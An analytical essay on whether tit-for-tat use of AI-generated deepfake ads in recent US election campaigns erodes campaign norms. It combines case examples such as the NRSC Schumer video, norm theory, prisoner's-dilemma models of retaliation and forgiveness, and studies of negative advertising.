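# Does tit-for-tat use of generative AI in elections erode campaign norms?

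## Campaign norms and the claim that AI retaliation wears them down

Political campaigns in the United States now make advertisements with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Some of these ads show an opponent saying or doing things that never happened. A much discussed example came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate. On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a partial federal government shutdown, it posted a 30-second AI-generated video of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer grinning and saying "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to the politics site Punchbowl News, but NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) pointed out that the site had published the quote only as text.

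Even reporters at right-leaning publications objected: one at the Washington Examiner called the video a slippery slope, and one at the Washington Free Beacon wrote of "a terrifying new world". By June 2026 Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* described such ads as "warping the unspoken norms of political campaigns". One account of how that might happen uses tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that starts with restraint and then copies the rival's last move. In this account, one campaign fakes its opponent, the opponent responds in kind, and both end up doing what they used to condemn. This is easy to confuse with the weaker observations that campaigns are using more AI or that one has retaliated. AI use could grow every year without any campaign answering a rival, and a campaign could retaliate once without standards falling for good.

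### What a campaign norm is

A campaign norm is an unwritten rule of campaign conduct that rivals expect each other to keep. Criticism and retaliation uphold it, rather than courts. The legal scholar Gould (2021) gives two American examples in *Codifying Constitutional Norms*: major-party presidential candidates take part in televised debates, though no law obliges them to, and candidates do not call for the prosecution of their opponents. A politician who breaks such a rule risks losing the next election, provoking other politicians, or feeling guilty. Laws could not easily replace these norms. Gould thinks that a statute forbidding candidates to lie to the public, for example, would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

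A norm also differs from a habit. Gould borrows an example from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who noted that the English of his day went to the cinema every week although no rule required it, whereas a rule did require men to bare their heads in church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's more exact version of the distinction. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, but they follow a norm because they prefer to conform *on condition* that they expect others to conform (an empirical expectation) and expect others to think one ought to (a normative expectation).

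The claim that retaliation erodes campaign norms is plausible because compliance can depend on what a campaign expects from others. Suppose a campaign manager doesn't fake an opponent because she expects the other side to refrain too, and expects reproach if she does it. Once the other side posts a fake, she loses at least the first of those reasons. A manager who refuses on principle would keep refusing whatever the opponent did.

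The scarcity of ads with convincing fake video before 2025 is weak evidence that campaigns were holding back. Restraint means not using a tactic that is available, legal and possibly useful, and until recently such video was barely available. NOTUS, a Washington news site, noted at the time of the Schumer ad that video generators released only weeks earlier could make realistic clips at a low price. The scarcity is still some evidence of restraint, because campaigns could always have hired an impersonator or spliced old tape, and the expectation that they don't fabricate footage of an opponent may well be older than the software.

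### How to tell that a norm has eroded

If campaign norms are eroding, breaches should become more common, each breach should draw weaker condemnation, and rivals should change what they expect of one another. None of these changes is conclusive on its own.

Breaches are the easiest evidence to count and to misread. Gould observes that it can be difficult to measure a norm's strength before someone breaks it. Norms about firing federal prosecutors did not look especially strong until a scandal over politicized firings under George W. Bush forced an attorney general to resign. A breach can leave a norm stronger than before if voters, the press, allies or the law penalize the offender heavily.

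Counting also requires agreement on what the norm forbids, and politicians have good reason to keep that unclear. In *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, Chafetz and Pozen (2018) distinguish the destruction of a norm, when someone openly flouts it and it ceases to exist, from its decomposition, when people gradually reinterpret it while claiming to comply. Their standard example of destruction is Franklin Roosevelt's third term. Decomposition is far more common, and they describe it along three axes, each with a clear counterpart in AI advertising.

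The content of the norm can shift. In its press release, the NRSC described its video as "visualizing" a comment Schumer had made, which presents the ad as a form of quotation. The norm can also come to bind fewer actors. An outside group, such as a super PAC, can buy election ads that the candidate then disowns. In a Texas Democratic primary in 2026, Colin Allred's campaign distanced itself from AI images of his opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, that a supportive PAC had made. Finally, people can widen the circumstances that excuse a breach. Chafetz and Pozen cite President Obama, who became more willing to stretch executive power on the theory that Republican obstruction justified it. "They did it first" is the same kind of excuse, and a campaign that uses it can keep professing the norm while breaking it.

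In April, Weigel (2026), in *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash*, called the reaction to the Schumer video "brief and minor" and wrote that after more NRSC fakes "Democrats stopped complaining about it." By October they were complaining again, at least when they were the targets. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, reported that after a Republican super PAC's ad showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments, he demanded its removal and spoke of a "slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate." Silence may mean that nobody objects any longer, or only that objecting gives the ad more viewers.

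Campaigns' expectations of one another matter most and are the hardest to observe. When critics attacked the Schumer ad, NRSC spokeswoman Joanna Rodriguez answered, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose". Her reply defended the ad, but it also predicted how other campaigns would behave. Such predictions can do damage even when they are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Campaigns that overestimate their rivals' willingness to use fakes could similarly abandon a norm that most of them still accept.

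### Which uses of AI strain a norm

Synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video made or altered with generative AI, includes many uses that offend hardly anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) divide campaign uses into operations, voter outreach and deception, and argue that the public reacts to each according to how far it seems to violate a norm. They showed 1,199 Americans short descriptions of campaign tasks and asked, among other things, whether each felt like a norm violation. Respondents disliked AI in campaigns generally but singled out the deceptive uses. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, instead classify uses by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or denigrates. Together, the two schemes give a rough scale.

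Back-office work is the least contentious use of AI in campaigns. Staff use language models to write copy, analyse data and build websites, and the few objections are mostly about jobs rather than fairness between rivals.

Flattering one's own candidate strains the norm a little more. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York City, appeared in an AI-made ad as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer, but no voter could have believed he had held those jobs. The Texas Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. This also flatters the candidate, but it includes a false statement of fact about how many people came.

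Campaigns can use obvious cartoons and satire to attack an opponent without trying to convince viewers that the images are real. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an AI-made ad in which the Tooth Fairy can no longer afford her job under Governor Kathy Hochul. Making an image obviously artificial lowers the risk for its maker and seems to make it only slightly less effective. An Indian political consultant told Daepp and colleagues that he had made a candidate's image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial, and he was satisfied that the message still got through.

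Realistic re-creations of real words are disputed. Rodriguez defended the Schumer video on the grounds that the words were Schumer's own. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, replied that the committee could have laid the quotation over a photograph, as campaigns often do, and that a fake video "cannot reasonably be argued" to be the same thing. Farid's argument is stronger, because video also shows how someone speaks. In print, Schumer had gone on to explain that his party had expected a fight over health care and prepared for it. The ad drops the explanation, and a narrator concludes that Democrats "love" the harm the shutdown is doing. Campaigns have long quoted opponents selectively, but the committee also invented a gloating expression for Schumer. The ad ends, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) noted, on an AI-generated close-up of a wide grin.

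Invented words and scenes strain the norm most. Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro boasts of speeding up data centers after their backers gave him $5 million. In Michigan, a super PAC ad showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed at a board game with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad disclosed in both writing and speech that it contained AI-generated material. That disclosure tells viewers the scene is artificial, but it does not make the scene a fair account of El-Sayed. The group defended the portrayal by saying that his public statements and associations supported it.

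These last two categories are deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. (Daepp and colleagues use the word only for hostile portrayals that also hide the use of AI, which would exclude the labelled ads.) The two categories can be hard to tell apart. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad built from real remarks by his opponent, James Talarico, about God and gender. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ad altered some of the wording and took some remarks out of context. The ad also set the remarks in a scene in which Talarico rewrites Genesis and draws on an open Bible in crayon. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that the AI label appears 20 seconds in. The new wording and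 setting make the ad closer to invention than re-creation, though a defender could call it re-creation.

Politicians themselves disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable, so the same ad can cross one person's line but not another's. Johnson, the target in the Texas primary, told Weigel that she disliked AI ads using her face but had no great problem with them. She objected to an image of her with Donald Trump and Kristi Noem, because "that's just never happened." Farid would have drawn a stricter line.

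### Four links in the claim

The claim that retaliation wears norms down is a chain, and it needs all four of its links.

The erosion claim requires a first breach, meaning conduct that plainly violated an existing norm. The Schumer video arguably meets this requirement, but the Tooth Fairy does not. The attitude of the person who breaks the norm also matters. In *Constitutional Norms*, Postema distinguishes infringers, who depart from a norm without meaning to challenge it, from entrepreneurs, who want to reform or replace it, and saboteurs, who want to destroy it. Rodriguez's "adapt & win" seems to express an entrepreneur's attitude.

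The rival must then use the tactic *because* the other side used it first. Two campaigns using AI in the same race do not establish this. In the 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district, one ad showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, and ads on his side showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole. This looks like retaliation, but both sides could have started using AI independently when the same software became available. Telling the difference requires knowing the order of the ads and, preferably, the campaigns' stated reasons for making them.

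The conduct must also continue after the provocation ends, because one angry reply late in a campaign is not a change of standards. The claim requires a low-norm equilibrium, a lasting state in which each side breaks the norm because it expects the other to, and neither gains by stopping alone. The natural test is the next race, when the candidates are new and have no earlier attack to answer. If they use fakes from the start, the norm no longer holds.

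Finally, the result must harm elections. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries less about AI duping people than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor added that viewers who recognize a fake may still think worse of its target. Jungherr and colleagues, however, judged that early fears of widespread harm from deepfakes were overstated and that evidence of actual influence was scarce. The harm doesn't depend on retaliation, either, because a single campaign that fakes its opponent could do all the damage Persily describes.

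Arguments with this many steps are weaker than they seem. If each of the four steps has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24 percent.

### Rival accounts

Perhaps one side adopts the tactic and the other abstains. Weigel reported that Republicans were confident Democrats would not match them ad for ad, because AI "slop" angers progressives and a candidate who criticizes data centers looks hypocritical using AI. "There's no prize for running an artisanal campaign," the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told him. Standards might still fall in this case, but not through retaliation. Democrats have not abstained entirely, however. Crockett and Cuomo used AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California posts AI imagery that parodies Trump. Newsom's posts are about the closest Democratic example of retaliation in kind in the record,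 though they are cartoonish.

Both sides may also adopt AI simply to save money and time. Rodriguez said it can save thousands of dollars, and hours if not days of work, which a campaign would want whatever its opponent did. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on deceptive deepfakes and neglected how candidates use AI to produce ordinary content at scale. If most of the growth in AI use is in ordinary content, a rise in the total is weak evidence that norms are eroding.

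In a more hopeful account, voters restrain campaigns. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Walker that left and right both distrust AI, and that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's quotations on their own. Weigel describes Democrats as betting on this kind of backlash. Something similar happened in India, where creators told Daepp and colleagues that they avoided deception because they feared for their reputations and feared the law. But the account depends on voters acting on their dislike of AI, and they may dislike it without doing so.

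Others hold that little has been lost. On this view, attack ads have always exaggerated, cartoonists have always put words in politicians' mouths, and an AI-generated Hochul at an expensive dinner belongs to the same tradition. When Democrats complained about one of his ads, Blakeman said it was satire. Chafetz and Pozen give this view some theoretical support, arguing that norms are always changing and that a norm's existence does not show that it deserves to survive. A norm that shielded politicians from ridicule would be a bad one. But caricature depends on viewers recognizing it as caricature, and the Schumer video's notice was in small letters in a corner of the screen.

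The five accounts lead to different expectations about what campaigns do.

| Account | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Retaliation wears the norm down | Campaigns turn to fakes after a rival does and cite the rival as the reason; later campaigns open with fakes |
| One side adopts, the other abstains | A lasting gap between the parties, with complaint or silence in place of imitation |
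| The tool is cheap | Use rises alike in races with and without a provocation, most of all in routine work |
| Voters restrain campaigns | Campaigns that fake an opponent lose support, and others retreat to labelled or obvious satire |
| Caricature continues | Ads stay recognizable as exaggeration, and targets answer with argument or mockery |

Several of these explanations could hold at once in different places. A difference between the parties cannot explain why two Republicans in Kentucky used deepfakes against each other. Primaries are therefore a better place to look for retaliation than a general election in which only one side uses deepfakes, because there the other side never responds in kind.

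## Game theory: when retaliation protects a norm and when it destroys one

A well-known result in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, is that in many games only the threat of retaliation keeps rivals restrained. Retaliation can still wear norms down, because a threat protects a norm only while it deters, and the damage starts when a campaign has to carry it out. A numerical example shows when each outcome occurs.

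### A single contest

Two campaigns, A and B, each decide whether to show restraint or publish AI-generated fakes of the opponent. The payoffs represent everything a campaign cares about, including votes, money and reputation. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fakes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by faking and 3 by showing restraint. If B fakes, A gets 1 by faking and 0 by showing restraint. So A does better by faking, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both fake and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

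In this contest, each campaign uses fakes because they help it, and would use them even if it were certain that the other would not, so neither is retaliating.

The example also assumes that campaigns prefer mutual restraint to mutual faking, which is far from obvious. If the fakes on both sides cancel out, each candidate's chance of winning is the same as if there had been none, so a campaign that cared only about winning would be indifferent. The gap between the payoffs of 3 and 1 has to come from something else, such as the money both sides spend on rebuttals, the reputation the winner carries into office, or distaste for faking. Where these matter little, campaigns gain little from mutual restraint.

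### Repeated contests

Rivals who expect to meet again can make their restraint conditional. Axelrod (2000), the political scientist whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, calls this prospect the "shadow of the future". It is usually measured by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which is the value of a payoff in the next contest relative to the same payoff now. δ is lower when a campaign is more impatient or a next contest is less likely. For a perfectly patient campaign, a δ of 1/2 means it expects two contests on average, and a δ of 2/3 means three.

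The harshest response to a fake is permanent retaliation: restrain until the rival fakes, then fake in every later contest. A campaign that faces this threat can restrain forever, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Or it can fake now for 5 and get 1 in every contest after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

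Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it works only if campaigns are more patient. A campaign can fake once, take one fake in return, and go back to restraint. It gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, and later payoffs are the same either way. Restraint is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

By the same arithmetic, permanent retaliation would not deter a campaign that cares only about winning. If mutual faking is worth 3 to that campaign, the same as mutual restraint, deterrence requires 3 ≥ 5 − 2δ. This holds only if δ is 1, and no campaign is that patient.

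Tit-for-tat has a further weakness. Suppose A fakes once and both campaigns then follow the strategy exactly. B copies A's fake while A copies B's earlier restraint, and they keep taking turns faking forever. From the moment it retaliates, B gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, and so on. If B had let the fake go, it would have got 3 every time, which is worth more whenever δ is above 2/3. The same patience that makes the threat of retaliation a good deterrent makes retaliating worse for B than letting the fake go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes tit-for-tat as generally not *subgame perfect*, meaning that two players who follow it are not always making their best replies once one of them has deviated.

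Permanent retaliation doesn't have this flaw, because once both campaigns expect fakes forever, neither gains by stopping alone. But that state is a low-norm equilibrium. The threat of ending up there deters both campaigns from using fakes, as long as neither ever breaks the norm.

Elections also have a known last day, which in theory should undo restraint throughout the race. If each week is one round of a game, both campaigns will use fakes in the final week because no later week remains in which to punish them. Both can foresee this, so restraint in the week before gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games with a known end much as they play games without one, except in the last few rounds. This can be rational if a player suspects even slightly that the rival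 is committed to tit-for-tat. A burst of fakes in the last week of a race would therefore be weak evidence of erosion, because we would expect one even where the norm otherwise holds.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Campaigns also make mistakes, as when a staffer posts a video that nobody approved or a campaign blames its rival for somebody else's ad. Suppose two tit-for-tat campaigns each have a 1 percent chance per contest of doing the opposite of what they intended. One of them will err about once in fifty contests. The error starts a feud in which they take turns faking until the next error, which is equally likely to restore restraint or to make both campaigns fake at once.

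In the long run, both campaigns show restraint in a quarter of their contests, both fake in another quarter, and only one fakes in the remaining half. Each campaign's average payoff is therefore (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25. A smaller error rate delays the first feud and makes each feud last longer, but the long-run shares stay the same. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when such errors are arbitrarily rare.

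Two campaigns may never reach the long run. If each has a 1 percent chance of erring in each contest, they have about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten contests without an error.

But errors in politics are probably more common than that, and they probably produce mistaken fakes more often than mistaken restraint. A campaign can easily mistake an outside group's fake for its rival's work, but it will seldom overlook a deepfake of its own candidate. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula for when the two kinds of error aren't equally likely. If mistaken fakes are three times as likely as mistaken restraint, the two campaigns spend only one contest in sixteen in mutual restraint, and their average payoff falls to about 1.7. If all the errors are mistaken fakes, both campaigns end up using fakes permanently.

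Forgiving some fakes prevents most of this. Molander found that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation. In the example, suppose a campaign forgives each fake with probability q. A rival that fakes once gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3). With probability 1 − q, it then suffers retaliation and loses 3 (0 instead of 3). If the rival cares about the future as much as the present, it has no reason to fake as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so the campaign can safely forgive up to a third of fakes. With a 1 percent error rate, two campaigns that each forgive a third of fakes both show restraint in about 94 percent of their contests, compared with 25 percent if they never forgive.

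A campaign can forgive less often when its rival is impatient. The limit on q becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about a quarter when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 2/3. When the limit is zero, retaliating every time barely deters the rival, so any forgiveness would remove the deterrent.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a similar degree of forgiveness in a simulation with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By Núñez Rodríguez and Neves's account, the simulation started with 99 random strategies and one that was almost tit-for-tat, and the more successful strategies spread at the expense of the others. At first the strategy closest to constant defection (here, faking) seemed about to take over. Then the near-tit-for-tat strategy rose. Much later, a generous strategy that forgave about a third of defections replaced all the others. Strict retaliation drove out exploiters well, but it did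 worse than forgiveness once they were gone.

Tit-for-tat became famous through Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played each other hundreds of times and tit-for-tat won twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later tournaments in which it did worse. In one, where each move had a 10 percent chance of changing, it came sixth of twenty-one, behind a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row. In a later one, modelled closely on Axelrod's, it came fourteenth of fifty.

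The side that made the mistake can also end the feud. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, describe a strategy in which a player accepts punishment for its own errors. After one mistaken defection, both players defect once. The player at fault then cooperates while the other defects, and cooperation resumes in the next round. A campaign could similarly take down the offending ad and not respond to the retaliation.

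None of this guarantees a good outcome. Campaigns usually act in turn, and *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulated turn-by-turn play with errors. The simulated populations settled into a cooperative mix led by a strategy called Forgiver, constant defection, or permanent retaliation.

### Adding a penalty

In the example so far, only the rival punishes a fake, but voters, the press, allies and the law may punish it too. Suppose each fake brings its maker a penalty, c. A lone faker now gets 5 − c, and two campaigns that fake each other get 1 − c each. A campaign gains by faking a restrained rival only if 5 − c is more than 3, so c must be below 2. It gains by answering a fake with a fake only if 1 − c is more than 0, so c must be below 1.

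| Penalty | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to a fake | Stable outcome of a single contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fake | Fake | Both fake |
| Between 1 and 2 | Fake | Restrain | One fakes, the other abstains |
| Above 2 | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

The least intuitive result is in the middle row, where a moderate penalty leaves one campaign faking freely and the other not faking at all. Whoever starts keeps the advantage, because the victim would lose more by faking back than by putting up with it. The campaigns could instead each fake with probability 2 − c, but that balance is unstable. If one expects the other to fake slightly more often, it does better to abstain, and the other then does better to fake every time. Lasting mutual faking is impossible in this range even in repeated contests, because each campaign would get less than 0 from it and can guarantee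 itself at least 0 by never faking.

A penalty c below 1 is too small to deter a breach in a single contest, but it lowers the δ at which retaliation can sustain restraint. Tit-for-tat now works when δ is at least (2 − c)/3, and permanent retaliation works when δ is at least (2 − c)/4. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 for tit-for-tat and from 1/2 to 3/8 for permanent retaliation. A public pledge between the campaigns might help in the same way, by increasing the penalty for a breach.

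The penalty could also depend on how common fakes are. Suppose a lone fake causes a scandal that lowers its maker's payoff by 2.5, but when both campaigns fake, people care less and each loses only 0.5. A campaign that breaks mutual restraint then gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by staying restrained, so neither has a reason to start faking. If both are already faking, each gets 0.5 and would get 0 by stopping alone, so neither has a reason to stop. Whether the campaigns fake therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

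This version fits the idea of an eroding norm better than the original dilemma, because in the original a campaign uses fakes regardless of what it expects its opponent to do. In this version, standards can also fall permanently without any retaliation. If fakes in other races convinced two campaigns that faking no longer caused a scandal, both might start at the same time.

### When the two sides face different costs

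Now suppose that faking carries no penalty for A and a penalty of 1.5 for B. A fakes regardless of what B does. B gets 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, if it responds with its own fakes and 0 if it abstains, so it abstains. A gets 5 and B gets 0. B abstains because the penalty is larger than the gain from responding, though an observer might credit it with higher standards. Weigel's Republican sources expected something like this of the Democrats.

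Repetition might still protect B, but only if B is willing to retaliate at a loss. If A keeps faking, B loses half a point in every contest to keep its threat credible. If A expects B to stop retaliating, A can expect 5 points in every contest, and restraint isn't worthwhile for A however patient it is.

*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) presents a formal model of a similar imbalance in constitutional hardball, meaning political moves that are legal but break settled expectations of how power is used. In the model, the law limits how far each party can tilt the electoral rules, and those limits determine how badly each would suffer if mutual restraint collapsed. If the limits are similar, each party can credibly threaten the other, and both hold back. If one party has much more legal room, it has little retaliation to fear, and restraint breaks down.

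They apply this to voting rights and to gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries for partisan advantage. American law forbids statutes that target people for their party but permits practices that weigh more heavily on city dwellers, minorities and the poor. As those groups have sorted into the Democratic Party, formally neutral rules have given Republicans more room for manipulation. The University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* attributes restraint to "fear of revenge".

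In the example, suppose neither side faces a penalty, but B's fakes are so weak that A still gets 2.5 when both fake. Permanent retaliation then deters A only if δ is at least 0.8, up from 0.5. If A gets 3 or more from mutual faking, retaliation can't deter A.

The model of Helmke and colleagues counts against the simple claim that retaliation erodes norms, because in the model restraint fails when one party can't retaliate effectively. How well the model applies to AI ads is less clear. A state law on such ads applies to both candidates in a race, so any imbalance in their ability to retaliate would have to come from their supporters, money or skill.

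### What real campaigns change

The two campaigns in the example are permanent rivals who see each other's actions clearly. Real campaigns differ in several ways, most of which make restraint harder.

Outside groups often have short horizons. A super PAC that donors set up for a single race has almost no stake in later ones, so its δ is close to zero and no threat of later retaliation will deter it. The candidate it supports may benefit from its fakes while disowning them, as Allred's campaign did with the images of Johnson, and may bear little of the penalty. Retaliation is also likely to miss the group, because the candidate is the obvious target. If that candidate had shown restraint, the retaliation looks unprovoked, and two campaigns that both meant to keep the norm can start a feud.

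Most candidates also face a given opponent only once, whereas parties face each other indefinitely. The NRSC and its Democratic counterpart compete every two years, in many states at a time, so a party committee has more reason than a candidate to worry about starting a cycle of retaliation. It can also respond to a fake in one state with a fake in another, so anyone who studies races one at a time can easily miss the retaliation. Retaliation is otherwise easier to observe in primaries, but primary candidates rarely face each other again, which gives them reason to use fakes even without provocation.

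Tit-for-tat also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a fake. The NRSC presented its Schumer video as a visualized quotation. If Democrats had responded with a video of a Republican saying invented words, each side could have believed the other broke the norm first. Between two tit-for-tat players, that disagreement has the same effect as the lopsided errors that lead to permanent faking.

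Disputed cases may weaken outside penalties too. *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham, 2025) analyses cases where public officials follow democratic rules but not everyone recognizes that they have. When some citizens protest and others acquiesce, each group has reason to suspect the other of partisanship, which makes it harder for them to act together against a real abuse later. Ingham is writing about threats to democracy, but penalties for campaign ads depend on similar coordination. If half the press calls a video a deepfake and half calls it satire, a worse video later may draw a weaker reaction. A campaign that wanted to lower the penalty for deepfakes would therefore have reason to start with borderline ones.

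In a race with more than two candidates, an attack can benefit someone other than the attacker. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari report a large field experiment during an Italian mayoral election, in which attacks strongly boosted the third main candidate, who was neither the attacker nor the target. This makes both attack and retaliation less attractive in a crowded race, because some of the gain goes to a bystander. Cooperation is also harder to repair among three players. Murase and Baek report that in a three-player version of the dilemma, a strategy must take account of at least the last three rounds, compared with two for their two-player strategy, to pass all their tests, which include recovery from mistakes and protection against exploitation.

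### Models of attack without retaliation

Economists and political scientists have modelled negative campaigning since the 1990s, and the best-known models explain who attacks whom without any tit-for-tat. In *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995), candidates divide their resources between promoting themselves and attacking. With two candidates, the front-runner attacks less than the challenger. With three, nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so every attack comes from the front-runner or targets them. A candidate who trails far behind the other two runs only positive ads.

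In Harrington and Hess's *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning* (1996), candidates use positive ads to shift how voters see their own ideological position and negative ads to shift how voters see their opponent's. The candidate with less personal appeal to voters runs the more negative campaign. Brueckner and Lee (2015) changed the model's assumptions about how voters choose and found that the more centrist candidate spends more on attacks. They argue that this is consistent with Harrington and Hess's result, although the two seem to conflict at first.

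In these models, candidates attack because of where they stand in the race, not in response to earlier attacks, so the models are a useful check on claims of retaliation. Suppose a challenger posts a deepfake of the front-runner and overtakes them in the polls, and a week later the former front-runner posts a deepfake of the challenger. The second deepfake may not be retaliation, because Skaperdas and Grofman would expect a candidate who has fallen behind to become the more negative of the two anyway. To show retaliation, one would have to compare that candidate with others who lost a similar lead but had not been deepfaked.

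### Telling the patterns apart

The number of fakes could rise because campaigns retaliate against each other, because both sides adopt a tactic that helps them whatever the opponent does, because only one side uses fakes, or because campaigns have settled into an equilibrium with weak norms. Judging from the example, each of these would probably leave different evidence.

| Pattern | After a rival's first fake | If the rival stops | When new candidates run next time |
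|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | The target starts to fake, more often than similar campaigns that nobody has faked | The target stops too | Both start with restraint |
| Common adoption | The target fakes no more than similar campaigns do | No change | Both fake from the start |
| One-sided use | The target complains or stays silent | The target may start to fake | The same side fakes |
| Low-norm equilibrium | Both sides expected it and fake already | No change, unless both expect the stop to last | Both fake from the start |

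The odd entry in the third row follows from the penalties. A campaign with a penalty between 1 and 2 gains by using fakes against a rival who abstains, but not by answering a rival's fakes. If the side using fakes stopped, the other might start. A campaign with a penalty above 2 would abstain either way, so whether a campaign starts using fakes after its rival stops could separate campaigns that refuse fakes from those that abstain only because fakes wouldn't currently benefit them.

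Common adoption and a low-norm equilibrium are the hardest to tell apart, because both campaigns make fakes from the first day in either case. Under common adoption, a campaign would make fakes of its rival even if it knew the rival was restrained. But in a low-norm equilibrium where the penalty for faking fades as fakes spread, both campaigns would stop if each were sure the other would stop too. A good test would therefore be whether they stop after making a pledge that both sides believe.

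Even the order in which ads appear can mislead, because the campaign that is slower to adopt a new video generator will seem to be retaliating. A better test would be an event that stops one side's AI ads for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as a platform removing them. If the other side then cut back too, retaliation would be the more likely explanation.

We can't tell from theory which pattern American campaigns are in, because the payoffs are invented. The thresholds depend on δ and c, which can be estimated only from evidence about real campaigns and voters. Even exact values might not be enough, because under a result known as the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can be in equilibrium with mutual restraint in all of their contests, in none, or in any share in between. The payoff table also omits the effects on voters, who might lose far more from mutual faking than the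 two points that each campaign loses. Voters might also lose something from mutual restraint if rivals extended it to criticism that voters needed to hear.

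## Studies of negative advertising: do candidates answer attacks with attacks?

Candidates seem to answer attacks with attacks, though probably much less strongly than the best-known estimate implies. The evidence comes from television ads, which candidates used to attack each other for decades before generative AI. Researchers have logged many of these ads by sponsor, tone and date. An attack ad is solely about the opponent, a contrast ad features both candidates, and a positive ad features only the candidate it supports. Many studies count attack and contrast ads together as negative.

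### How strongly attacks predict attacks

Two early studies of presidential campaigns found that candidates attack more when their opponents attack them. Haynes and Rhine (1998) examined attacks that reached voters through the press during nomination contests, and Damore (2002), in *Candidate Strategy and the Decision to Go Negative*, examined when presidential candidates choose to attack.

The best-known estimate comes from Richard Lau and Gerald Pomper, who studied US Senate campaigns from 1988 to 1998. They found that candidates were more negative when their opponents went negative. The effect was "almost a one-for-one feedback", meaning that if one campaign was 10 percentage points more negative, the other was nearly 10 points more negative too. Challengers, Republicans, candidates with few resources and candidates for open seats were also more negative than others. Lau and Pomper called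 the feedback "Mutually Assured Detraction", a slightly misleading name because the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction explains why neither side attacks.

*Who let the dogs out?* gives a smaller figure, based on daily data from 248 races for the House of Representatives in 2000, 2002 and 2004. It recorded whether each candidate ran any negative ads on each of the 69 days before the election. Other things equal, candidates were about 88 percentage points more likely to run a negative ad if they had run one the day before, but only 3.5 points more likely if their rival had, an effect the paper calls minor.

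The response is far from one-for-one, but it is too large to call "minor" because small daily effects build up. If a rival goes negative and stays negative, the candidate's chance of running a negative ad gradually rises by about 28 percentage points (0.035 divided by 1 − 0.876). Half of that increase comes within six days.

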